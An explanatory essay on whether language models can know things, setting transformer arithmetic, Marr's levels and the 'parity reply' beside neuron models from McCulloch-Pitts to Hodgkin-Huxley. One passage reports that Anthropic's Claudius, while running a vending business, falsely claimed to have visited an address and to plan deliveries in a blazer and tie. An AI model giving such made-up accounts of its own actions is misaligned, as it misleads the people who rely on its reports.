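# Do computational descriptions of neurons and brains count for or against saying that language models know things?

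## What language models and neurons do, and what it means to say that something knows

A language model is a neural network trained to predict the next piece of text, and usually trained further to converse and carry out tasks. Critics say it cannot know or understand anything because it only does arithmetic. A common reply is that equations also describe neurons, yet people know things.

### How a language model turns text into a prediction

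A language model works on tokens, which are words or parts of words. Tokens need not mean anything by themselves. *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) gives the example of "unhappiness", which one common method splits into "un", "h" and "appiness". Each token has an index number, which the program replaces with a list of numbers, or vector. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), a widely used textbook, gives 768 and 1,024 entries as possible lengths for this vector. Tokens with related meanings tend to have similar vectors, so the vector for "sweet" is closer to the one for "honey" than to the one for "soup".

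The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Most current models use a design called the transformer, which Jurafsky and Martin (2025) describe step by step in an earlier draft of the textbook. One operation in each layer, attention, mixes information between tokens. The program first transforms the vectors using tables of learned numbers, so training can determine which kinds of similarity count. It then compares the current token's vector with those of the tokens before it by taking dot products, which means multiplying two vectors entry by entry and adding up the products. A high total means that the vectors are similar. The program converts these totals into weights that sum to one, and then adds up the vectors in proportion to their weights. In the sentence "The chicken didn't cross the road because it was too tired," the word "it" could refer to the chicken or the road until the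 last word arrives. Attention lets the numbers for "chicken" and "road" enter the numbers for "it".

The layer's other main operation feeds each token's vector separately to a large set of artificial units. Each unit multiplies each input by a weight, adds the products and applies a simple function to the sum, such as replacing any negative result with zero. After each main operation, the program adds the result to the token's vector. A model may have 12 to 96 or more such layers, each with its own weights.

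The last step is to get from the final vector to a word. The model stores one vector for each word it can produce. As an example with invented numbers, suppose the text so far is "The capital of Texas is", the vector at the end of it holds only two numbers, (2, 1), and the vocabulary has only three words. The program scores each word by taking the dot product of (2, 1) with that word's stored vector.

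| Candidate | Stored vector | Score | e to the power of the score | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Austin | (1, 2) | 2×1 + 1×2 = 4 | 54.6 | 0.867 |
| Dallas | (1, 0) | 2×1 + 1×0 = 2 | 7.4 | 0.117 |
| banana | (−1, 2) | 2×(−1) + 1×2 = 0 | 1.0 | 0.016 |

The last two columns show the conversion of scores to probabilities, which engineers call softmax. The program raises the constant e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides each result by the sum of the results, here 63.0. The probabilities are all positive and sum to one. A difference in scores becomes a ratio of probabilities, so Austin, which scores two points higher than Dallas, is about 7.4 times as probable. The program then picks the most probable token or, depending on a setting, sometimes a less probable one. It adds that token to the text and runs the whole calculation again.

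Real models do the same thing with far more numbers. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, for example, has 405 billion learned numbers. Critics who say that a language model only does arithmetic are right about the calculation itself, which is all arithmetic except for looking up vectors and drawing random numbers to choose tokens.

### What training changes

Training changes the weights, including the stored vectors, until the calculation tends to give the right token a high probability. Nobody types the fact about Austin into the program.

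Suppose a training text continues "The capital of Texas is" with "Austin". The training program measures the error as the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to "Austin", which is 0.14 in the example above. It then calculates a small change to each weight that would reduce the error, and makes those changes. If one such step changed only Austin's stored vector, from (1, 2) to (1.2, 2.1), the score would rise from 4 to 4.5, the probability would rise from 0.867 to 0.915, and the error would fall to 0.09. In practice, each step adjusts weights throughout the network, including those in the layers that produced (2, 1). Meta's engineers trained Llama 3.1 405B in this way on more than 15 trillion tokens. After training, the weights don't change while people use the model. Jurafsky and Martin point out that a model loses whatever it picks up from a conversation when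 the conversation ends.

They divide the training of current models into four stages. The phrase "trained to predict the next token" exactly describes the first, pretraining, which uses huge amounts of web text. Pretraining alone does not produce a usable assistant. When users asked an early model to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, it continued with a request to explain the theory of gravity to a six-year-old, as a web page might. Instruction tuning addresses this by training the model to predict only the tokens of good responses in a collection of instructions and answers. In preference alignment, people or other models compare two candidate responses, and training makes the chosen one more probable and the rejected one less so. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards uses problems with checkable answers, such as sums, and rewards the model for getting them right.

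So the phrase is out of date as a description of training, though it still describes the output. A fully trained model produces one set of token probabilities after another, but after the later stages of training those probabilities no longer estimate how a text from the web would continue. Millière and Buckner (2026) add in *The Philosophy of Language Models* that, even for pretraining, the goal that shaped a system does not fully describe what the system does. A network trained only to predict text may come to translate between languages or solve mathematical problems, and researchers have to study the trained network to find out whether it has.

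### What a neuron does

A neuron is a cell that receives signals from other cells and sends out signals. Most of its inputs arrive at synapses, junctions where the sending cell releases a chemical, and a neuron in the human cortex typically has thousands of them. The chemical opens channels in the receiving cell's membrane, charged atoms flow through, and the voltage across the membrane shifts slightly up or down. At rest, the inside of the cell is roughly 70 thousandths of a volt below the outside. If enough inputs arrive close together to push the voltage past a threshold, other channels open and the neuron produces a spike, a jump in voltage that rises and falls within a millisecond or two. The spike travels along the cell's output fibre and triggers the release of chemicals at synapses onto other neurons. A given neuron's spikes are all about the same size and vary mainly in when and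 how often they occur. Experience changes the strength of synapses, and most neuroscientists regard these changes as a main basis of learning.

A neuron resembles an artificial unit, which also combines many weighted inputs into one output. In 1943 Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts proposed a simplified mathematical model of the neuron as a logical element, and early neural networks grew out of it. But Jurafsky and Martin say that the networks in today's language models are called "neural" only for historical reasons and no longer draw on that biology. An artificial unit is a step in a calculation, with no membrane or spikes, and the shared name is not evidence that it works like a neuron.

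### Marr's three levels

The same process can have several correct descriptions. David Marr, a neuroscientist who studied vision, argued in 1982 that a full understanding of any information-processing system needs three. The computational level describes what problem the system solves and why. The algorithmic level describes how the system represents the problem and the procedure it uses to solve it. The implementational level describes the physical parts that carry out the procedure.

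Marr's everyday example is a shop till. At the computational level, the till adds prices, and addition is the right operation because a customer should owe the same amount whatever order the goods go through in. At the algorithmic level, it might hold the prices as decimal digits, add them column by column from the right, and carry. It could use binary digits instead and still give the same total. At the implementational level, an old till uses toothed wheels and a new one uses a chip. Someone who says that wheels are turning inside the old till is right, but the till is still adding.

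Knowing how a large language model is built and trained does not let anyone predict what it will be able to do or determine how it arrives at a particular answer. Keller and Eisenmann observe that all three levels look at first as if they were already known, since engineers understand the chips, the software specifies the sequence of multiplications, and the developers chose the training objective. But the general recipe is the same for every question, and the procedure that deals with questions about state capitals, if there is one, lies somewhere in billions of weights that no person set.

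Ameisen and colleagues (2025), as summarised by Keller and Eisenmann, looked for such a procedure in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. Single artificial units are hard to interpret because many respond to several unrelated things. The researchers therefore looked for features, which are patterns of activity across many units that match one recognisable concept, and drew a graph of which features feed into which. When they asked the model for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, the graph showed two steps, from Dallas to Texas and then from Texas to Austin, although the word "Texas" was not in the question.

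The method works only for some kinds of prompt, people have to label and group the features by hand, and some features make no sense to anyone. When it works, it gives an algorithmic description of an event that is also entirely a series of multiplications and additions. Both descriptions can be correct. Neither contains the word "knows", and whether the Dallas result supports using that word depends on what counts as knowing.

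### Knowing, understanding and being conscious

A knowledge attribution is a claim that someone knows something, such as that Austin is the capital of Texas. The claim is correct only if the thing known is true. Knowing also requires more than producing the right words, since a recording can do that, but philosophers disagree about what else is required.

We can sensibly assess a language model's statements without deciding whether the model knows anything. *The Polite Liar* (2025) treats a model's sentence "The capital of France is Paris" as a knowledge claim, something put forward as true and justified, without crediting the model with beliefs or any other mental state. If a model states that a parcel will arrive on Tuesday but has no access to the tracking data, its statement is unjustified in the same sense.

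Knowing how to do something is different from knowing facts about it. Many people can ride a bicycle but cannot say how they stay upright, and a person could memorise a book on swimming and still sink. A language model that writes grammatical Spanish has at least an ability, but this does not show that it knows any facts about Spanish grammar. Nor would reciting the rules correctly show that it could write the language.

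Understanding usually means more than holding separate facts. Keller and Eisenmann report that Mitchell and Krakauer characterise it as causal knowledge about concepts and the relations among them. Keller and Eisenmann also report a distinction from Chen and colleagues that explains much of the disagreement. On ability-based accounts, a machine understands a subject if it performs well enough across the relevant tasks. On model-based accounts, it also needs suitable internal representations of the subject. Two people may therefore agree on every test result and still disagree about whether a system understands.

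In their 2024 letter *LLMs don't know anything*, Goddu, Noë and Thompson reply to Yildirim and Paul, who had proposed that language models have "instrumental knowledge". *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) describes this as knowledge in the limited sense of statistical connections that make useful predictions possible. Yildirim and Paul also considered whether models might use it to build something closer to human knowledge of the world. The letter rejects both ideas and illustrates the gap between prediction and understanding with coloured lights on a wall. Someone who repeatedly sees green, yellow, red can predict that green comes next, but may have no idea that a traffic light outside produces the pattern, or what would change it. Goddu and colleagues also compare a language model to a map, which does not know the way home. Both are tools, they argue, and the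 knowledge belongs to the people who make and use them.

Arithmetic plays almost no part in that argument. Its objections are that the model is an instrument with no tasks of its own, and that guessing what comes next does not teach anyone what makes things happen. The lights are a good example of learning by watching alone, but they fit the later stages of training less well, because the model's own responses then determine the reward. Goddu and colleagues would probably not count that as acting, since they hold that language models do not really do anything.

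Whether a system is conscious, meaning that being that system feels like something, is a different question from all of these. Millière and Buckner treat it separately from representation, belief and reasoning, and they report an emerging consensus among philosophers and cognitive scientists that current language models are unlikely to be conscious. Some think that consciousness depends on the fine-grained workings of living, metabolising bodies. Others think that a machine could be conscious but that the transformer lacks features that are necessary for consciousness according to leading theories, such as feedback loops that maintain internal states. The public seems less doubtful, since 67 per cent of adults in a United States survey attributed at least some degree of consciousness to ChatGPT.

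A person in dreamless sleep still knows that Austin is the capital of Texas. Knowing a fact therefore does not require any experience at the time, and a model's lack of experience would not by itself show that it knows nothing. But the sleeper will wake up, so the example cannot show that something that is never conscious could know a fact.

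## The argument that arithmetic leaves no room for knowledge, and the reply that brains fall to it too

When asked for the capital of Texas, a language model gives "Austin" a higher probability than "Dallas" by multiplying and adding numbers. Some critics think this is enough to show that it does not know the answer. The computer scientist Michael Wooldridge, for example, called a language model "just a statistical algorithm" and added that "it does not think or consider". *Three frameworks for AI mentality* (Shevlin, 2026) quotes him and several others who reason similarly, and replies that their reasoning is "as readily applicable to human minds".

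### The two arguments, premise by premise

Critics rarely write the arithmetic objection out in full. One way to do it is this:

1. Everything a language model does is arithmetic.
2. If everything a system does is arithmetic, the system knows nothing.
3. Therefore, a language model knows nothing.

The first premise is close enough to true. The second does most of the work, and critics seldom defend it. People who give the parity reply attack it by turning the same reasoning on brains:

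1. Equations can describe everything that neurons do.
2. If a complete description in arithmetic shows that a language model knows nothing, then a complete description in equations shows that people know nothing.
3. People know things.
4. Therefore, a complete description in arithmetic does not show that a language model knows nothing.

In *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2024) compare the objection to arguing that brain activity "could not possibly implement cognition" because it is "a collection of neural firings".

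Anyone who agrees that people know things can use the reply without a theory of knowledge. Its first premise is a factual claim about neuroscience, and a critic might doubt that the equations are complete. But the second premise is easier to resist. Equations describe a planet's orbit, but the planet does not calculate its path. The computer that runs a language model does multiply and add. So a critic could say that carrying out arithmetic rules out knowledge, while merely behaving as equations predict does not. This difference disappears if brains compute too. Even if they don't, the critic still has to explain why carrying out arithmetic would stop a system from knowing anything.

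Much of the objection's appeal comes from the word "only". "It only does arithmetic" can mean that every step is arithmetic, which is true. It can also mean that no other description of the model is true, including "it knows that Austin is the capital of Texas". The critic set out to prove this second claim, so establishing the first and then relying on the second assumes the conclusion.

### "Justaism" and demands for consistency

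In *The Problem of Human Specialness in the Age of AI* (2024), Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist then working on AI safety at OpenAI, mockingly called this habit of argument "justaism", from "just a". His examples are the claims that GPT is just a next-token predictor, a function approximator, a gigantic autocomplete, or a "stochastic parrot", meaning a system that strings words together by probability without grasping their meaning.

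His main complaint is that people use such phrases to settle both whether AI will match or overtake people at various tasks and whether it will ever really think. Someone could answer yes to either question and no to the other. When a commenter on his blog wrote that GPT only seems to interpret sentences and only seems to learn, Aaronson replied that it would then only seem to change civilisation. This is a fair point about the effects of AI, but it doesn't show that GPT interprets sentences.

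Aaronson also appeals to consistency, but he draws on Alan Turing's imitation game, in which a judge exchanges written messages with a hidden person and a hidden machine and tries to tell which is which. We credit other people with minds largely because of how they talk and act. Aaronson suggests that if a machine's conversation were indistinguishable from a person's, we would be "meat chauvinists" to refuse it the same credit. His argument is that the same behaviour should count as evidence in both cases, whereas the parity reply is that the same kind of mechanism should be treated alike in both, so a critic could accept either and reject the other.

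Hussain, Mata and Wulff (2025), in *A rebuttal of two common deflationary stances against LLM cognition*, distinguish two forms of justaism. One is "it's just a next-token predictor", where the critic infers that the trained system must be simple because its training goal is simple. They reply with a deliberately silly comparison: evolution favours whatever leaves more descendants, so by the same logic humans are "just next-child producers". A simple goal can still produce a complicated system, such as the human brain.

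The comparison is imperfect, as Hussain and colleagues admit, because the environment in which humans evolved was arguably richer than a collection of web text. Another difference is that evolution gave people the ability to learn what the capital of Texas is but not the answer, while training gives a model both. Neither difference makes it valid to infer a simple system from a simple goal. But the comparison concerns only how training and evolution shape systems, so it does not address a critic who cares only about what the finished model does when it runs.

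The second form is "it's just a machine". In its strongest version, cognition is human by definition, so saying that a machine has it misuses the word. Hussain and colleagues accept that this is logically valid but think it too restrictive to be useful, since researchers have learned much by applying concepts once reserved for humans to other animals. Critics who hold a milder version accept that machines could have cognition in principle but demand very strong evidence, because people readily see minds in simple programs. Hussain and colleagues reply that people have also tended to exaggerate how special human minds are. Both tendencies are real, but knowing about them does not tell us which one is at work in a particular case.

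They ask critics to apply the same standard to humans and language models. If someone reduces a language model to its training goal, "we must show why the same reductionism should not apply to humans as well". They leave open whether a critic could show this. They exempt more substantial arguments from their criticism, such as John Searle's Chinese Room, a thought experiment in which a man answers questions in Chinese by following rules without understanding the language.

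### The redescription fallacy

In 2024, Millière and Buckner gave the error a more precise name, the redescription fallacy. People commit it when they infer that a system lacks some mental capacity merely because its workings can be described in simpler, non-mental terms. Millière and Buckner apply the term to people who dismiss language models as statistical calculations, next-token predictions or linear algebra, which is arithmetic on lists and tables of numbers. They give the example of a piano, which is a set of hammers that strike strings. It would be absurd to conclude from this description that pianos cannot produce harmony, because harmony depends on which hammers strike which strings and when, and the description leaves that out. Similarly, "multiplying and adding" leaves out how training has arranged the multiplications.

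The piano example shows that we cannot tell what a whole process achieves from a list of the kinds of step in it. It does not show that arithmetic can amount to knowledge. We know that pianos produce harmony because we can hear it, but nobody can check a language model for knowledge that directly.

Millière and Buckner allow that a low-level description could support the critic, but the critic would need evidence that a system of that kind is incapable of the capacity in question. For other capacities, their 2026 survey cites some evidence of this type from complexity theory, the branch of mathematics that studies how much work different problems require. These results prove limits on what a transformer can compute under certain conditions, so there are some problems it cannot solve unless engineers change its design or the way it generates answers. This is a reasonable way to argue from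 a mechanism to an inability, but a similar proof about knowledge would first need a definition of knowledge precise enough to use in a proof, and the arithmetic objection doesn't define knowledge at all.

The 2026 survey uses the name for a narrower fallacy, which is to infer that because pretraining teaches a model to predict tokens, the model does nothing else and so cannot reason. Millière and Buckner point out that this confuses the goal of training with a description of the trained system, and that it overlooks the later stages of training.

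The change matters for anyone who uses the fallacy against the arithmetic objection. Later training is a good answer to "it was only trained to predict the next token", but not to "it only does arithmetic", because a fully trained model still does only arithmetic when it runs. Only the 2024 version, which uses the examples of linear algebra and the piano, answers that objection.

### Architectural redundancy

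Shevlin sets out the reasoning behind many of these claims as the architectural redundancy argument. On this view, a complete description of the procedure a system follows makes any mental description of the system superfluous. Because we know how the model arrives at "Austin", for example, we don't need to say that it knows the answer.

Shevlin's response relies on Marr's levels of description, which he illustrates with how people detect temperature. The task is to monitor whether it is too hot or too cold, the procedure is to compare the firing rates of warm-sensitive and cold-sensitive cells, and the physical parts are nerves that run from the skin to the brain. None of these accounts makes another unnecessary. Shevlin notes that Marr's scheme has no level for the feeling of being warm, because Marr mainly studied parts of the mind. A description of the whole person may need further levels.

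On this view, matrix multiplication belongs to the algorithmic level of a language model and next-token prediction to the computational level. Descriptions at these levels leave open whether a psychological description is also true. The redundancy argument applies equally to human minds, because cognitive scientists are trying to give the same kinds of account of people. Suppose they one day work out every step by which a person recalls a friend's name. If the argument were sound, their success would show that nobody ever remembers a name, but it would be more natural to say that they had explained how people remember names.

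But Marr's scheme shows only that several descriptions of one system can be true together, not that any of them is mental. The shop till has a task, a procedure and a set of wheels, and hardly anyone thinks that it knows what anything costs. Shevlin claims no more than this, and he allows that some mental concepts are tied to a particular mechanism, in which case facts about the mechanism could rule them out.

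### Does the arithmetic compete with knowledge, and is it a better explanation?

In *Deflating Deflationism*, Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025) examine the same reasoning in more detail. (Shevlin is one of the four authors, so the two papers are not independent.) They look at arguments that use facts about how a model works, or how it came about, to undermine the evidence of a mind that its behaviour seems to give. They distinguish two types, either of which can draw on the model's training or on its mechanism. In a superfluity argument, the critic claims that we do not need the mental state to explain the behaviour. In an exclusion argument, the critic claims that the system is the wrong kind of thing to have the mental state, so the state cannot be the explanation.

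| | Superfluity | Exclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Models learn from text in which people report experiences, so we do not need experiences to explain why models produce such reports. | Training did not involve sharing thoughts with a listener, and understanding language requires that. |
| Mechanism | Next-token prediction explains why a model seems to assert things, so we do not need beliefs to explain it. | A model's outputs come from matrix multiplication without a body, and only a system with a body can feel pain. |

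The arithmetic objection is usually a superfluity argument from mechanism, which claims that a mechanistic explanation of a model's behavior makes a mental one unnecessary. Grzankowski and colleagues hold that a superfluity argument works only if the non-mental explanation competes with the mental one, so that accepting the first means giving up the second, and is also the better explanation.

A wet pavement illustrates the first test. If we learn that a street-cleaning lorry has just gone past, we lose our reason to think it rained, because the lorry and the rain are competing explanations. If we learn that water molecules are clinging to the stone, we have as much reason to believe it rained as before. Matrix multiplication seems to be the second kind of explanation, one that describes what a model does without competing with the claim that it knows things. Most people accept that a neuroscientist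 and a friend can both be right about why someone reached for a glass, one citing nerve signals and the other thirst. Grzankowski and colleagues ask why the two kinds of explanation should exclude each other only when the system is a language model.

They make a similar point about training. "Predicting the next token" covers many tasks, though the phrase suggests a single, rather mindless one. To continue "2 + 2 =" correctly is to give the answer to a sum, and to complete "All men are mortal, Socrates is a man, therefore Socrates is" is to draw a logical conclusion. A model might do either by reasoning or by repeating a familiar sentence. It is predicting the next token in both cases, so we can't tell from that description which one happened.

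The second test is whether the arithmetic is the better explanation. The critic's best argument is that it is simpler, because if the arithmetic already accounts for every output, adding knowledge seems unnecessary. Grzankowski and colleagues answer that simplicity decides between explanations only when they are otherwise equally good, and that these are not. They use the Sally-Anne task, in which Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves, Anne moves it to a box, and the question is where Sally will look when she returns. If we explain a model's correct answer by saying that it can work out what other people believe, we commit ourselves to predicting that it will also cope with other stories about mistaken beliefs. We make no such prediction by saying that it multiplied matrices, because it would also have multiplied matrices to get the answer wrong.

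This is true of the general statement that a model multiplies matrices, but not of the calculation itself. Anyone who has the weights can work through the sums and get the exact probability of every possible next token, and no explanation in terms of beliefs comes near that accuracy. But each calculation covers only one case. If we replace the marble with a set of keys, we have to do all the sums again, and we still won't know what the two cases have in common. Mental explanations can describe such patterns briefly, but we have to test whether the descriptions are correct.

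Language models can fail the test. In an old riddle, a boy survives a car crash that kills his father, and a surgeon says, "I can't operate. That boy is my son!" The expected answer is that the surgeon is his mother. Grzankowski and colleagues cite examples from 2024 in which models gave this answer even when the riddle stated that the mother had died. Those models had apparently learned to link the answer with the riddle's general form. This counts against the idea that they had reasoned it through, although people make similar mistakes. Many people answer "two" when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, without noticing that it should be Noah.

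Such failures are what we would expect if the model relies on superficial patterns. Critics sometimes say that the arithmetic explanation predicts them, but a model that reasoned properly would also run on arithmetic. Relying on superficial patterns is a matter of how the model uses its arithmetic, and evidence of it can seriously weaken the case that a system understands. ELIZA, a chatbot from 1966, seemed to some users to understand them, although it mostly matched keywords and turned their own sentences back into questions. Someone who learns this can predict which inputs ELIZA will handle badly, and has good reason to withdraw the claim that it understands. Learning only that ELIZA runs on a computer would not give them that reason.

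### Two ways out for the sceptic

Grzankowski and colleagues argue that the sceptic must either accept that the argument works against human minds too or explain why it works only against language models.

A few philosophers have taken something like the first option. Eliminativists such as Paul Churchland argue that a mature neuroscience may show that beliefs don't exist. There is also a serious argument that mental and neural explanations compete even in people. If the firing of certain neurons is enough to make my arm move, then my wanting a drink seems to play no part in causing the movement, unless it has two complete causes. Many philosophers would rather accept two complete causes than give up the idea that wants make people act. Jerry Fodor wrote that it would be "the end of the world" if it weren't literally true that his wanting something makes him reach for it.

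A sceptic can escape the parity reply by accepting that people don't know anything either, because the reply assumes that they do. But this does little to help most critics of language models, who want to say that a geography teacher knows the capital of Texas and the model doesn't. That contrast disappears if nobody knows anything.

Most sceptics will therefore want the second option, and they have many differences to choose from. The linguist Emily Bender and her colleagues argued in 2021 that a model's text has no communicative intent behind it, in part because its training "never included sharing thoughts with a listener". Other critics say that a model's words lack grounding, a connection to the things they are about. Goddu and colleagues object that a model is only a tool. Any of these might be a good reason to deny that a model knows things.

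In each case, though, the critic has replaced the arithmetic objection with a different one. If a model can't understand because it lacks communicative intent, then a system of living cells that lacked such intent couldn't understand either, and arithmetic wouldn't count against a system of chips that had it.

Grzankowski and colleagues think the replacements face two problems. The first is to show that models lack the feature. Bender and colleagues took it as obvious that a model does not represent its reader's state of mind. But preference training rewards a model for responses that people like, and keeping track of what people want would help it get those rewards. The second problem is to show that the capacity requires the feature. Cognitive scientists have long disputed whether a mind needs a body, for example, so a critic cannot simply assume that it does.

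Grzankowski and colleagues conclude that the prospects for exclusion arguments are "bleak", which seems too strong. A model could benefit from tracking its readers' wishes without actually doing so, and researchers would have to look inside the model to find out. The dispute about whether minds need bodies also leaves open the possibility that they do. But Grzankowski and colleagues do establish that critics need to argue for each of these claims separately.

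### Why training history makes a better argument

Arguments based on how models are trained are harder to apply to people too. Shevlin explains this with a second kind of redundancy, which he calls causal. When a friend says she is tired, we normally take that as strong evidence that she is. Language models also often produce sentences about their own thoughts and feelings, but they learned from an enormous amount of text in which people describe their inner lives, so we should expect such sentences whether or not the models have inner lives. Supposing that these reports are also true would be unnecessary at best, and at worst would require an implausible coincidence.

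In architectural redundancy, the arithmetic and the mental state are two descriptions of one system at one time, and both can be correct. The training history, by contrast, is a rival account of where the behaviour came from. As with the street-cleaning lorry, once we know about it, the behaviour no longer gives us the reason we thought we had.

People also learn words such as "tired" differently, through years of dealing with other people and with their own bodies rather than from trillions of tokens of other people's reports. So a critic can use the argument against a model's reports of tiredness without doubting a friend's. Grzankowski and colleagues, who reject most superfluity arguments, accept that this one plausibly passes the test of competition.

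A model's reports about itself can also be false. Anthropic had a copy of its model Claude, nicknamed Claudius, run a small vending business in the company's offices. According to Shevlin, Claudius claimed to have visited an address in person and announced that it would deliver goods in "a blue blazer and a red tie". People often write such things truthfully, but Claudius had no body and could do neither.

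According to Shevlin, a model's training history gives us reason to doubt its reports as evidence of mental states, but it is not strong evidence that the model has none. A parrot that has learned to say "I'm hungry" may be hungry, even though its saying so is very weak evidence that it is.

The argument is also much weaker against knowledge of facts than against experience, because people normally come to know facts by reading about them, but they don't get toothache by reading about it. Suppose a model answers "Austin" because its training text included the fact that Austin is the capital of Texas. That explains why it gave the right answer. But most people who know the capital of Texas also learned it from a book, a map or a teacher, and nobody concludes from this that they don't know it. So a sceptic who relies on training history needs a further reason why learning from text gives knowledge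 to people but not to models.

Training history can still undermine the claim that a model has a more general ability. Millière and Buckner compare a model that met the test questions during training to a student who finds the answer key online. The student's high mark is poor evidence that he understands the subject. How much this matters depends on what we credit the student with. A student who memorised the answer to "What is the capital of Texas?" may well know it now, but memorising the answer to an algebra problem does not show that he can do algebra.

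### Pocket calculators and the limits of the reply

So far, the parity reply has served to remove an objection. People sometimes use it as if it did more, and argue roughly as follows:

1. Brains compute, and people know things.
2. Language models compute.
3. Therefore, language models know things.

The example of the brain shows, at most, that a system can compute and also know things. It doesn't show that language models know things because they compute, which would follow only if computing were enough for knowing. By the same argument, a pocket calculator would know that 7 × 8 = 56, and few people believe that.

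Someone might accept that the calculator knows a little arithmetic. Grzankowski and colleagues mention accounts of belief loose enough to include simple chatbots and chess computers, since a system only has to make simple assertions or choose between actions according to its circumstances. But a person who says this about a calculator is relying on a particular theory of belief, not on the comparison with neurons.

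Ned Block's 1981 thought experiment, now known as Blockhead, shows why doing much more than a calculator may not be enough for a language model to count as knowing things. Block imagined a machine whose programmers had stored a sensible reply to everything a judge might type. It would talk like an intelligent adult by looking up each reply in an enormous table. Most philosophers agree that it would not be intelligent. If they are right, it matters how a system produces its answers, and critics of language models are justified in asking about the mechanism. But "it does arithmetic" is too general an answer, because it does not distinguish looking up a stored reply from working one out.

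Language models are not literally Blockheads. Millière and Buckner cite evidence that the models produce text not in their training data and can memorise only a limited amount. In their earlier paper, they recommend starting from the assumption that a model is only retrieving stored answers and testing it against the evidence. The parity reply cannot help test that assumption, because it would be equally true of a model that had memorised everything and one that had memorised nothing.

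Some critics of the arithmetic objection also think that models have certain mental states, and they argue for this separately. Grzankowski and colleagues start from how we ordinarily attribute minds. They cite the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad, who observed that if we had written to a pen pal all our lives, we would not need to meet them to conclude that they had a mind. Grzankowski and colleagues think we should likewise attribute a mind to a system that converses coherently and shows wide knowledge, until someone gives a good reason not to. A calculator does neither, so this argument gives no reason to attribute a mind to it. The arithmetic objection is supposed to be a good reason to withdraw the attribution from language models. If the parity reply defeats that objection, the attribution stands unless someone finds a better one.

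The value of the reply therefore depends on whether a person already counts a model's fluent, informed answers as some evidence of knowledge. For someone who does, it matters a good deal, because it shows that the arithmetic does not undo that evidence. But if the answers are no evidence, perhaps because the training text would produce them whether or not the model knew anything, then defeating the objection gives no reason to think the model knows things. Hussain and colleagues do not take up this dispute. They argue only that critics should not dismiss language models for being machines or for learning to predict tokens, and they make no positive case for or against cognition in them.

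## How neurons are described in equations

The parity reply assumes that equations can describe everything neurons do. People often put this more loosely and say that a neuron "just computes". Scientists have described neurons mathematically for more than a century, using anything from a single rule about when a neuron fires to thousands of linked equations. Each description covers only part of what a neuron does, so support for the assumption depends on what the equations predict and how well researchers have tested them.

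### Neurons as logical units

McCulloch and Pitts (1943), in *A Logical Calculus of the Ideas Immanent in Nervous Activity*, started from the fact that a neuron either produces a spike or does not. They could therefore treat each spike as a statement, "this neuron fired at this moment", which is either true or false. They divided time into steps, each as long as the delay at a synapse. In their model, a unit fires at one step if, at the previous step, the number of active excitatory inputs reached the unit's threshold and no inhibitory input was active.

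A unit with two excitatory inputs, X and Y, and a threshold of 1 fires if either input is active. With a threshold of 2, it fires only if both are. If X is excitatory, Y is inhibitory and the threshold is 1, the unit fires only if X is active and Y is not.

No single unit of this kind can fire only when exactly one of its two inputs, X and Y, is active. To fire for X alone and for Y alone, it would need both inputs to be excitatory, and then it would also fire when both were active. Three units can do it. Unit A fires for "X but not Y", unit B fires for "Y but not X", and unit C fires if A or B did.

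| X | Y | A: X but not Y | B: Y but not X | C: A or B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| silent | silent | silent | silent | silent |
| active | silent | fires | silent | fires |
| silent | active | silent | fires | fires |
| active | active | silent | silent | silent |

McCulloch and Pitts proved that if such a network has no loops, one can write a logical sentence for each unit that specifies exactly which inputs at which earlier steps make it fire. Conversely, if a sentence combines statements about the inputs at particular earlier steps using "and", "or" and "not", and is false when every input is silent, then some network has a unit that fires exactly when the sentence is true. The sentence must be false when every input is silent because nothing in these networks fires without excitation.

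McCulloch and Pitts used the method on a real illusion. A cold object that touches the skin for a moment can feel hot, but if it stays there longer it feels only cold. They wrote this as two logical sentences about heat and cold receptors and worked out a network that would behave this way. Many other networks would too, and they pointed out that behaviour alone is not enough to tell which one a person has.

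Networks with loops can do more, because activity can circulate indefinitely, so a unit's firing can depend on something that happened long ago. McCulloch and Pitts added that a network with a tape to read and write on could compute exactly the same numbers as a Turing machine, Alan Turing's abstract model of step-by-step calculation. John von Neumann later used their theorem to argue that such a network could do anything that someone can describe completely and unambiguously.

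All of this would be true of the units even if brains contained nothing like them. To apply it to neurons, McCulloch and Pitts had to make five assumptions, among them that a neuron's past activity doesn't change its threshold and that the structure of the network never changes. They knew that neurons learn and tire. They showed that a larger, unchanging network could imitate one that changes, but they warned that "neither of us conceives the formal equivalence to be a factual explanation". They thought that thresholds in living cells vary continuously with electrical and chemical conditions. They also believed that inputs add up within a neuron only if they arrive within about a quarter of a millisecond of each other, whereas later models allow tens of milliseconds.

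### How a membrane produces a spike

McCulloch and Pitts took the spike for granted. Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley explained how it happens, using the giant axon of the squid, an output fibre thick enough to take an electrode inside. They began the measurements in Plymouth in the summer of 1947, according to *The 70‐year search for the voltage‐sensing mechanism of ion channels*, and published their model in 1952. With the terms in a slightly different order from the version in *CellExcite*, a paper on simulating such cells, their equation for the voltage is:

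C × dV/dt = I − gNa × m³h × (V − ENa) − gK × n⁴ × (V − EK) − gL × (V − EL)

V is the voltage across the membrane, and dV/dt is how fast it changes. C is the membrane's capacitance, the amount of charge needed to change the voltage by one unit. I is any current an experimenter injects. The other three terms are currents that flow through the membrane. Sodium carries one, potassium carries another, and the third is a steady leak of other charged atoms.

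These three currents follow the same pattern. Each g is the greatest ease with which that current can flow, or maximum conductance. Each E is the voltage at which the current would stop and reverse, so the further V is from E, the harder the charged atoms are driven across. The letters m, h and n stand for gates, with values between 0 (shut) and 1 (open). Each gate moves towards a target value that depends on the voltage, at a speed that also depends on the voltage:

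dn/dt = (target value of n − n) / time constant of n

The equations for m and h have the same form. A spike begins when a rise in voltage opens the m gates. Sodium flows in and raises the voltage further, which opens more m gates. The h gates respond more slowly, and they shut off the sodium while the n gates open and let potassium out, so the voltage falls again.

To get these equations, Hodgkin and Huxley measured currents with a voltage clamp, a device that holds the membrane at a chosen voltage and records the current needed to keep it there. They separated the sodium current from the potassium current and recorded how each developed at many voltages. They then chose the maximum conductances, the curves that relate each gate to the voltage, and the powers of three and four so that the equations matched the recorded currents.

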